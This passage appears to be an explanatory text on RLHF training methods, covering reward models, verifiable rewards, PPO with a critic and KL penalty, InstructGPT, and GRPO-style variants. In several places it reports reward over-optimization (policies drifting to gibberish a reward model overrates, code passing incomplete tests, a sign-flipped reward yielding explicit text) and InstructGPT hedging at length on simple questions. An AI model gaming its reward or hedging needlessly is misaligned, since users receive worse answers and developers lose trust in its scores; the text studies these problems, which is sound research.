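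Both reward models make the same number of mistakes, but only mistakes among the top outputs cause quality to peak and then decline, because strong optimization selects almost exclusively from those outputs. *Chasing the Tail* concludes that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks the best outputs correctly. A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary outputs therefore poorly predicts how much one can optimize against it before quality declines.

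One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the improved model's outputs and retrain the reward model, much as Christiano and colleagues did throughout training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less than the one before. Another remedy is to train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a sign that a score is uncertain, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes.

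### Rewards from checkable answers

Training on mathematics and programming tasks can use a verifiable reward instead of a reward model. A program compares the final answer with a stored one, or runs the code against a set of tests, and typically assigns a reward of 1 or 0.

It partly returns to automatic metrics, since a fixed rule again compares the output with something prepared in advance. But the comparison is far more reliable, because every correct solution to an equation ends in an equivalent answer, whereas good translations of a sentence can share few words.

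The check also needs no labelers, and it works equally well on unfamiliar outputs. A reward model is least reliable on those outputs, and a long training run leads the policy towards them. Verifiable rewards therefore suit long training runs on problems with definite answers, an approach that DeepSeek-R1 made popular in 2025.

An automatic check can still reward the wrong thing. A solution may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and a program may pass an incomplete set of tests without solving the problem. Many requests, such as for advice or an essay, have no answer to check.

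For open-ended requests, some developers use rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another language model applies to each answer. Rubrics are more explicit than a reward model's single number, but training can over-optimize them too. In one run on medical questions in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the measure of true quality peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, true quality dropped 22 points from its peak.

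## The RLHF update: PPO, the critic and the KL penalty

A reward model scores each finished output with one number, and most early RLHF systems used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) to update the language model using that number. In RLHF, PPO is REINFORCE with a critic and two restraints. One limits how much the policy changes on a single batch of samples, and the other limits how far it moves from the supervised model over the whole run.

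### Four models in memory

*Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) points out that this kind of training needs four models at the same time:

| Model | What it computes | Does training change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the outputs and gives the probability of each token | Yes |
| Reference model | Its own probability for each token the policy wrote | No |
| Reward model | One score for each finished output | No |
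| Critic | The reward still to come, for each prefix | Yes |

The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the supervised model from which the policy starts. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the largest policy and its reference model had 175 billion parameters each. The reward model and the critic had 6 billion each, for a total of 362 billion. Ouyang and colleagues kept the reward model and critic small to save computation, and because larger reward models were unstable in training and so less suitable as a starting point for the critic.

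According to Lambert, starting the critic as a copy of the reward model became standard with InstructGPT. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier tried sharing parameters between the policy and the reward model. This failed because they had at most 60,000 human labels for training the reward model but two million sampled outputs for training the policy.

### One update in order

With the settings that Ouyang and colleagues used, one round of training goes as follows:

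1. Draw 512 prompts.
2. Let the policy sample an output of up to about 1,000 tokens for each prompt, and store the probability of every sampled token.
3. Score each finished output with the reward model.
4. Compute the reference model's probability for each sampled token, and charge the policy for the difference.
5. Let the critic estimate the value of every prefix.
6. Combine the score, the charges and the values into an advantage for each token.
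7. Split the batch into eight parts of 64 outputs, and take one gradient step on the policy and the critic for each part.
8. Discard the samples and start again with the updated policy.

Ouyang and colleagues trained on 256,000 outputs over 500 rounds, taking 4,000 gradient steps in total. Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on two million outputs and took four gradient steps per batch, each using the whole batch.

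Step 3 can go wrong if an output is cut off at the length limit. Lambert warns that reward models give unpredictable scores to such fragments. Ziegler and colleagues avoided the problem by giving a fixed score of −1 to any story continuation without a period in the right place.

### The KL-penalized reward

Let $h_{t-1}$ be the prefix before token $y_t$, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the policy that wrote the batch and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The reward for each token is

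$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid h_{t-1})} \;+\; \begin{cases} R(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an output has three tokens, the score is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
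| Policy's probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reference model's probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Logarithm of the ratio | 0.69 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Reward | −0.07 | 0.02 | 1 |

The total reward is 0.95. The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. The penalties for a whole output, averaged over the policy's samples, sum to $\beta$ times the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative. On-policy distillation minimizes the same divergence, with a teacher in place of the supervised model.

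The KL penalty depends on the parameters, but the algorithm treats it as a constant when computing the gradient. This adds no bias because the omitted term is $-\beta$ times the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is zero for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias.

#### The best policy under the penalty

The policy that maximizes the penalized reward has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

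where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve the formula for $R$ and substitute the result into the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second has its minimum value, zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$.

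Suppose a model can write only three summaries: a dull one, a good one and a piece of gibberish that the reward model overrates. The best policy then depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| | Dull | Good | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference model's probability | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 1$ | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Best policy, $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
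| Best policy, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

As the penalty weakens, the probability of the good summary rises and then falls almost to zero, while the average score keeps rising. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained summarizers against a flawed reward model. The penalty reduces the effect of the reward model's error on outputs that the reference model would almost never write, but it doesn't correct the error.

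Training may stop well short of this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues used a task with a known reward to estimate the highest reward possible at each distance from the reference model. After two million samples, PPO was still clearly below that estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### From melodies to language models

Jaques, Gu and colleagues introduced the KL penalty to sequence generation in *Sequence Tutor* (2016), through work on music. They objected that MIXER and the actor-critic translator used supervised training only as a starting point, which reinforcement learning could then overwrite. That is risky if the reward describes only part of what people want. They took their remedy from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent is penalized for departing from a given policy.

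Jaques and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. They kept one copy frozen and trained a second copy with rewards for following rules of melody, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. The objective was the reward divided by a constant $c$, minus the KL divergence from the frozen copy, which is equivalent to the RLHF objective with $\beta = c$. They optimized it with Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, whereas RLHF uses a policy gradient.

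In the original network's melodies, 63% of the notes were part of an excessive repetition. After training with the frozen copy, fewer than 0.1% were. A network trained on the rules alone lost what it had learned from the songs. The frozen copy gave that network's notes an average probability of about 0.026, or 1 in 38, the same as for random choices among the 38 available actions.

Listeners preferred melodies from the network trained with the penalty to those from the original network, which shows that the rules helped. They heard none from the network trained on rules alone, so this comparison can't show whether the penalty helped.

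A second experiment, on generating drug-like molecules, shows a limit of the KL penalty, which discourages only outputs that the reference model gives a low probability. The network learned to get a high reward by writing long chains of carbon, and Jaques and colleagues had to add penalties for this. Even then, it tended to produce simple molecules with a lot of carbon, partly because the reference model also gave carbon a high probability.

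Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to large language models and credited Jaques and colleagues for it. They gave three reasons for using it:

- It keeps the outputs varied, because the divergence contains the policy's negative entropy. Adding only the reference model's log-probability to the reward would make a single output optimal.
- It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.
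- It keeps the text coherent and on topic. The labelers judged only whether a continuation was, for example, positive, so the penalty had to supply the rest of the task.

Without the KL penalty, a model trained to write text that a classifier of product reviews rated as positive produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Rewarding entropy, which encourages variety, also led to gibberish when the reward made no reference to the original model.

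Training can produce text that is fluent but bad, as happened when a programming error reversed the sign of the reward while training continued to favor natural language. The labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model learned to write only those, whatever the prompt. Ziegler and colleagues were asleep at the time and noticed only when the run had ended.

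Two runs with the same $\beta$ could end at quite different distances from the reference model. In some experiments Ziegler and colleagues therefore adjusted $\beta$ after each batch to reach a chosen divergence $K$:

$$\beta \leftarrow \beta\,(1 + 0.1\,e), \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - K}{K},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\Big)$$

The clip function replaces any value outside the given range with the nearest limit. With a target of 6 and a measured divergence of 9, $e$ would be 0.5 without clipping. Clipping reduces it to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%. Lambert reports that most current systems use a fixed $\beta$.

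### Generalized advantage estimation

Step 6 has to decide how much to trust the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, gave the usual formula, which builds on Sutton's family of temporal-difference methods. With $V(h_t)$ for the critic's estimate after $t$ tokens, it is

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_t) - V(h_{t-1})$$

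Here $\delta_t$ is the temporal-difference error and $V(h_T)$ is zero. RLHF usually sets the discount factor $\gamma$ to 1, as Ziegler and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues did. That leaves $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1:

- With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is $\delta_t$ alone. This is a one-step critic, which judges a token only by its immediate reward and the change in estimated value.
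- With $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate values cancel, and the advantage is the sum of all rewards from token $t$ onward minus $V(h_{t-1})$. This is REINFORCE with a learned baseline.

Take the three-token output above, with rewards of −0.07, 0.02 and 1, and suppose the critic's values are 0.5 before the first token, 0.8 after it and 0.3 after the second. The advantages are:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
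|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.23 | −0.48 | 0.70 |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.70 |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

Apart from the KL penalty terms, the first and last rows match the temporal-difference and REINFORCE weights calculated earlier for the same critic values. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the second token still gets blame, but much less.

Schulman and colleagues considered bias worse than noise, since more samples reduce noise but not bias. They also noted that a $\gamma$ below 1 biases the gradient even if the critic is perfect, whereas a $\lambda$ below 1 does so only if the critic is wrong.

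A fixed $\lambda$ works badly for very long outputs. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the temporal-difference error at token 1,000 reaches the first token with a weight of $0.95^{999}$, or about $10^{-22}$, so the first token's advantage depends almost entirely on the critic's intermediate estimates. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adopts the solution from *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which sets $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha T)$ for an output of $T$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the final outcome keeps a weight of about 0.14 at the first token, however long the output is.

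Many programs then rescale the advantages in each batch. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* found that this greatly improved results. But rescaling also keeps the gradient about equally large throughout training, and the model slowly got worse towards the end. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) leaves the advantages unscaled.

### The importance ratio and the clipped objective

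Generating text takes much longer than computing a gradient, so it pays to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the samples. PPO corrects for this with an importance ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid h_{t-1})}$$

At the first step, when every ratio $\rho_t$ is 1, the gradient of the average of $\rho_t \hat A_t$ is the ordinary policy gradient. At later steps, the ratio corrects for the change in the token's probability but not for the change in the probability of the prefix before it, so the objective is reliable only while the policy stays close to $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

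*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), or TRPO, made this precise with a theorem, which *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) restates:

$$J(\pi) \ge L(\pi) - C \max_h \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid h)\big)$$

$J$ is the true expected reward, $L$ is its estimate from the old policy's states, and $C$ is a constant. The two sides are equal at the old policy, so any step that raises the right side also raises the true reward. It is hard to find one penalty strength that suits every problem, so TRPO instead maximizes the estimate within a trust region, a fixed limit on the average divergence. This requires a complicated approximate solution at each step and does not work when the policy and the critic share parameters.

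Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the trust region with an objective that ordinary gradient steps can maximize:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token affects the gradient as follows:

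| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Raises its probability | Raises its probability | No effect |
| Negative advantage | No effect | Lowers its probability | Lowers its probability |

In the three-token example with $\lambda = 0.5$, the first token has a positive advantage and stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen from 0.6 to 0.72. The second has an advantage of −0.13 and stops contributing once its probability has fallen to 0.32. If updates for other samples raise its probability to 0.52 instead, the ratio is 1.3, the unclipped term is −0.169 and the clipped term is −0.156. The minimum is the unclipped term, so the gradient still lowers the probability. The third token starts at a probability of 0.9, so its ratio can never reach 1.2.

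Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further from its old value, but it sets no hard limit. The probability can still change after the token stops contributing to the gradient, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters.

Schulman and colleagues compared the options on seven simulated robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1:

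| Restraint on the update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 0.76 |
| Best adaptive KL penalty | 0.74 |
| Best fixed KL penalty | 0.72 |
| Clipping with $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 0.70 |
| None | −0.39 |

The negative score comes from one robot that ended up far worse than random. The policy update clearly needs some limit here, but the choice between clipping and a penalty matters much less. Across 49 Atari games, PPO learned fastest on 30, but ACER, one of the two competing methods, had the best final score on 28.

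The KL penalties in this table serve a different purpose from the one in RLHF. They compare the policy with the version that generated the current batch, which changes as the policy is updated. After 500 batches of small steps, the model could be far from where it started. The RLHF penalty compares the policy with the same supervised model throughout training, so clipping cannot replace it.

### InstructGPT

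Ouyang and colleagues applied this update to GPT-3, with about 40 contractors supplying the human judgments. They worked in three stages:

1. **Supervised training** on answers that labelers wrote for about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Reward model training** on rankings of four to nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts.
3. **PPO** on 31,000 prompts from customers, without any human labels.

Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few examples in its prompt 71% of the time. People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

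These comparisons combine the effects of all three stages, because GPT-3 had only learned to predict text from the internet. The contribution of reinforcement learning is clearer in the comparison with the supervised model from the first stage, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. Training the largest InstructGPT model with PPO took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

InstructGPT also made new kinds of mistakes. When asked why one should eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, and it hedged at length on simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their labelers rewarded cautious answers and that the reward model learned to do the same. The KL penalty would not prevent the hedging if the supervised model also assigned it a high probability.

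#### Mixing in pretraining gradients

After PPO, the model did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the loss by adding a second term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining text}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

with $\beta = 0.02$ and $\kappa = 27.8$. The new term is ordinary next-token training on text from GPT-3's original collection, with eight pretraining examples for every sampled output. They called this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they usually mean by InstructGPT. The scores below are for models with 175 billion parameters and a few examples in the prompt:

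| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

On the first three tests, most or all of the loss arose during PPO, and the pretraining term reversed most or all of it. The loss on HellaSwag had already occurred in the supervised stage. Gaps remained when the prompt contained no examples. On SQuADv2, PPO-ptx scored 59.9 and GPT-3 scored 64.3. Labelers liked the outputs of PPO and PPO-ptx about equally well.

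A stronger KL penalty did not have the same effect. Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with the original GPT-3 as the reference model. The scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered, and the reward dropped sharply. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the model's own answers to customers' prompts, which seldom resemble these tests.

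The pretraining term in PPO-ptx has the same form as the likelihood terms of 2015 and 2016, but it helps the model keep skills that the task does not exercise. MIXER's cross-entropy term kept the search manageable, and the actor-critic translator's kept the model from putting all its probability on one word. Both earlier terms used human-written answers to the same inputs as the reinforcement learning, so they helped with the task itself, whereas PPO-ptx uses unrelated text.

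### Where PPO with a critic is still in use

Wei and colleagues write that open-source developers have largely given up critics since DeepSeek-R1 did well without one in 2025. Some developers still use critics when each sample takes a lot of time or compute to produce. *T1* (2026) trains agents for long command-line tasks, using PPO with a critic as large as the policy and the old clipping limit of 0.2. In its main run, the critic trains for a full pass through a set of tasks before the policy's first update.

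*T1* sets $\gamma = \lambda = 1$, so its critic supplies only a baseline and never replaces the reward. This is closer to the REINFORCE-critic method that Bahdanau and colleagues tested than to their full actor-critic method. Qi and colleagues revived another idea from Bahdanau's paper by showing the critic the reference answer or the grading criteria, which the policy cannot see. With one sampled output per prompt, their method did at least as well as a method that compares several outputs.

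In more than 1,200 training runs, Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO, which uses the average reward of several outputs in place of a critic. PPO generally did better with small batches. On mathematics problems, GRPO had matched or overtaken every version of PPO by the time batches reached about 1,000 outputs. On command-line tasks it matched PPO only at about 2,000, the largest size tested, and that result comes from a single training run per setting. Larger batches average out GRPO's noise but cannot remove the bias from a critic's errors. When the two methods perform equally well, GRPO uses less compute.

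### The parts and their ancestors

| Part of the RLHF update | Ancestor | Problem it solves |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | MIXER, 2015 | A random model earns no rewards worth comparing |
| Training on sampled outputs | REINFORCE, 1992 | The score has no usable derivative, and the model must learn from its own prefixes |
| Reward model | Learned rewards for robots and Atari games, 2017 | No formula measures what readers want |
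| Critic | The pole-balancing system of Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983 | One reward at the end gives a noisy gradient |
| Generalized advantage estimation | Sutton's temporal-difference methods, 1988 | A critic reduces noise but adds bias |
| Importance ratio and clipping | TRPO, 2015 | Several steps on one batch can ruin the policy |
| KL penalty | KL control, and *Sequence Tutor*, 2016 | The policy drifts to text that the reward model overrates |
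| Pretraining gradients | The likelihood terms of MIXER and the actor-critic translator, 2015 and 2016 | Training on one kind of prompt damages other skills |

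## Training without a critic: ReMax, RLOO and GRPO

PPO uses a critic to reduce noise in the gradient. SCST and the leave-one-out baseline had already done this without a critic, by comparing a model's outputs with one another. Since 2023, researchers have applied both ideas to RLHF.

### The case against the critic

A critic takes up a lot of memory because it is usually about as large as the policy and has to be trained as well. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out that training a model takes more than four times as much memory as running it, because the computer also has to store gradients and other intermediate results. They estimate that the critic accounts for about half of the memory PPO needs.

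The ReMax paper compares ReMax with PPO by training the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on four GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. PPO fit only if it moved part of its data to slower memory, and one pass through 45,000 samples took 6.0 hours. ReMax, which has no critic, fit without this step and took 2.4 hours.

A critic can also add noise instead of removing it. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, judge a critic by its explained variance:

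$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $V$ is the critic's prediction. Suppose four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. A critic that predicts 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 has an explained variance of 0.71, so subtracting its predictions removes most of the variance. A critic that predicts 0.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 has an explained variance of −1.61, which makes it worse than a constant baseline.

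When Pan and colleagues trained a language model to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the critic was worse than a constant for roughly the first 150 steps. During this time, the gradients were unusually large and the success rate was low and unstable. Learning sped up when they used the average reward instead of the critic for the first 50 steps, or trained the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand.

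Li and colleagues argue that a critic is of little use in RLHF. A critic helps most when complete episodes are slow to run or the environment is random, as in robotics. In RLHF, a language model with fewer than 10 billion parameters usually finishes an answer within three seconds, appending a given token to a text always produces the same new text, and the reward model scores only the complete answer.

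Starting from a supervised model also matters. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, note that reports of REINFORCE failing on text came from models with random or weak starting parameters. They examined a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after supervised training. From the second token on, it gave about 60% of the probability to a single token and more than 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. Its samples therefore vary much less than the vocabulary size suggests.

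Some baseline is still necessary. When Li and colleagues applied REINFORCE without one to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the gradients were very noisy and the reward did not improve.

### Removing PPO's parts one at a time

Ahmadian and colleagues tested which parts of PPO are needed to train a language model. They first varied $\lambda$, which sets how much the advantage relies on the critic's intermediate estimates. At $\lambda = 1$, the method is REINFORCE with a learned baseline. This setting gave the highest reward, and the reward dropped with each lower value they tried (0.95, 0.5 and 0), so the bias from the critic's estimates hurt more than the reduction in noise helped.

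They then looked at clipping, which was active less than 5% of the time. Turning it off, and then removing the importance ratio too, did no harm and may have helped slightly. But they took only two gradient steps per batch, so the policy had little time to move away from the version that generated the samples. Ouyang and colleagues took eight steps per batch for InstructGPT. Clipping may matter more with more steps per batch, or when the samples come from an older version of the model.

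Finally, they treated each output as a single action and replaced the learned baseline with a running average of all past rewards. They compared this version with PPO and with RLOO, which uses the leave-one-out baseline. The table gives the percentage of outputs that GPT-4 preferred to a reference output, for summaries and for two models trained on dialogue:

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue, Pythia model | Dialogue, Llama model |
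|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE per token, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE per output, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two outputs per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four outputs per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four outputs beat PPO by 10 to 32 points. The largest gap probably overstates PPO's disadvantage. With the Llama model, PPO's dialogue answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, and GPT-4 was asked to pick the more helpful answer, which is seldom a very short one. Ahmadian and colleagues also tried three learning rates for RLOO but only two for PPO, and used no human judges. The second and third rows are a closer comparison, in which the running average did at least as well as a baseline that requires training a second network.

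### Four ways to compute the baseline

**ReMax**, like SCST, uses the reward of the greedy output as an unbiased baseline. In each iteration, it generates two outputs per prompt and trains one network, while PPO generates one output and trains two networks. In the Llama 2 experiment, with both methods using the slower memory, ReMax spent 10.6 seconds generating and 25.8 seconds training, compared with 5.1 and 52.9 seconds for PPO. Both reached the same average reward.

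This exchange is worthwhile when generation is fast. It is less so for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, because generation can take up most of the training time and ReMax uses the greedy outputs only for comparison.

**RLOO** trains on every output it generates and uses each one's reward in the baseline for the others. With two outputs per prompt, it makes the better one more probable and the worse one less probable, in proportion to the difference between their rewards.

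**GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization) samples a group of $K$ outputs for each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}$$

Every token of output $i$ gets the advantage $\hat A_i$. GRPO keeps PPO's importance ratio and clipping. Its original form also keeps the KL penalty, but makes it a separate term in the objective instead of subtracting it from the reward.

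**REINFORCE++** computes the mean and standard deviation over the whole batch, so it needs only one output per prompt. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) reports that the method also keeps PPO's importance ratio and applies the KL penalty at each token.

The last three methods give the following advantages for the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1. For REINFORCE++, the example assumes that 80% of the outputs in the whole batch are correct, which gives a mean reward of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. ReMax is missing because its advantages depend on the greedy output's reward.

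| Method | Advantages | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2/3, −2/3, −2/3, 2/3 | Yes |
| Group mean only | 1/2, −1/2, −1/2, 1/2 | Yes, apart from a constant factor |
| GRPO | 1, −1, −1, 1 | No |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.5, −2, −2, 0.5 | Nearly, for large batches |

The second row is 3/4 of the first because of the factor $(K-1)/K$ from the leave-one-out formula, which a higher learning rate cancels. GRPO's standard deviation differs from one prompt to the next, so no single learning rate can cancel it. In REINFORCE++, each output's own reward affects the batch's mean and standard deviation, but the effect vanishes as the batch grows.

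Verifiable rewards reduce memory use further, because an automatic check replaces the reward model. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the KL penalty can be dropped as well, since there is no longer a reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. Without the penalty, training needs no reference model, so the policy is the only one of PPO's four models that has to stay in memory.

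### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's guide *What Broke & Why*, traces GRPO to the 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced it to reduce the cost of training. GRPO's best-known use came a year later in DeepSeek-R1. One model in that project, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without supervised training on worked solutions. *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes the recipe as GRPO with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format.

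The model had 685 billion parameters, so a critic of the usual size would have meant training another 685 billion. Liu and colleagues gave 500 mathematics problems to the model before and after this training. Most of the answers that had been wrong became correct, and the answers became about eight times as long:

| Average length in characters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
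| Incorrect answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

R1-Zero skipped a stage that MIXER had depended on, but pretraining had already given it a policy that sometimes succeeded. Liu and colleagues gave several pretrained models eight attempts at each problem and found that all of them produced enough correct answers for reinforcement learning to begin.

### What GRPO's two divisions change

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts whose outputs nearly all earn the same reward. If four of eight outputs are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division doubles the advantages. If only one is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33, and the division triples them.

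When rewards are 0 or 1, the division changes how much weight each prompt gets but not the average direction of its update. With groups of eight samples, a prompt the model solves 10% of the time gets on average about 25% more weight, relative to its true gradient, than one it solves half the time. Extra weight on hard prompts might be useful, but prompts the model solves 90% of the time get the same extra weight.

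GRPO also divides each output's contribution by its length. With an advantage of 1, each token of a 100-token answer gets a weight of 0.01, and each token of a 400-token answer gets 0.0025. For wrong answers with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.01 and −0.0025. Training therefore favors short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones.

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". They instead divide by the same constant for every output, such as the maximum length. In a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, both methods produced longer outputs as the reward rose. After the reward had nearly stopped improving, GRPO's outputs kept getting longer, but Dr. GRPO's did not. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter. The main benefit was shorter outputs at similar accuracy.

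They suggest that the length bias also contributed to the growth of R1-Zero's answers, which many people had taken as a sign of developing reasoning skills. The bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it favors shorter correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers grew by the same factor as its incorrect ones.

The division by length predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every piece of text has the same length, so the division is harmless.

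### Groups with equal rewards

A group whose outputs all receive the same reward contributes nothing to the gradient. With eight outputs per prompt, this happens less than 1% of the time on a problem the model solves half the time, 43% of the time at a success rate of 90%, and 92% of the time at 99%. As the model masters its training problems, less of each batch contributes to the gradient, which becomes noisier.

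DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, addresses this with dynamic sampling. It discards groups whose outputs all receive the same reward and draws new prompts until the batch contains enough groups with both correct and incorrect outputs. This keeps the number of useful prompts constant but requires more generation. It does not help with problems the model never solves. Other methods handle these by supplying part of a solution.

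DAPO also raises the upper clipping limit. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches 0.012. A higher limit lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. According to Verma, the DAPO paper reports that DAPO scored higher on AIME than the R1-Zero recipe in half as many training steps. In the same paper, plain GRPO scored far lower and its training collapsed.

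### Where the comparisons of 2026 disagree

Choi and colleagues count GRPO and its variants among the most widely used methods for training on verifiable rewards. Whether they work better than a critic depends on the task. Pan and colleagues compared them on three tasks in which the model acts step by step and on mathematics problems. FrozenLake is a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, and WebShop is a simulated online store. The table gives the best success rate during training, in percent:

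| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.5 | 33.2 |
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| Switching between critic and average | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

The last row shows the paper's own method, which uses the critic as its baseline when the critic's explained variance is positive and the average reward otherwise. It did best on every task, which suggests that the better baseline can change within a single training run. The differences between PPO, GRPO and DAPO on mathematics are too small to mean much, since each score comes from only 32 problems with 16 attempts each.

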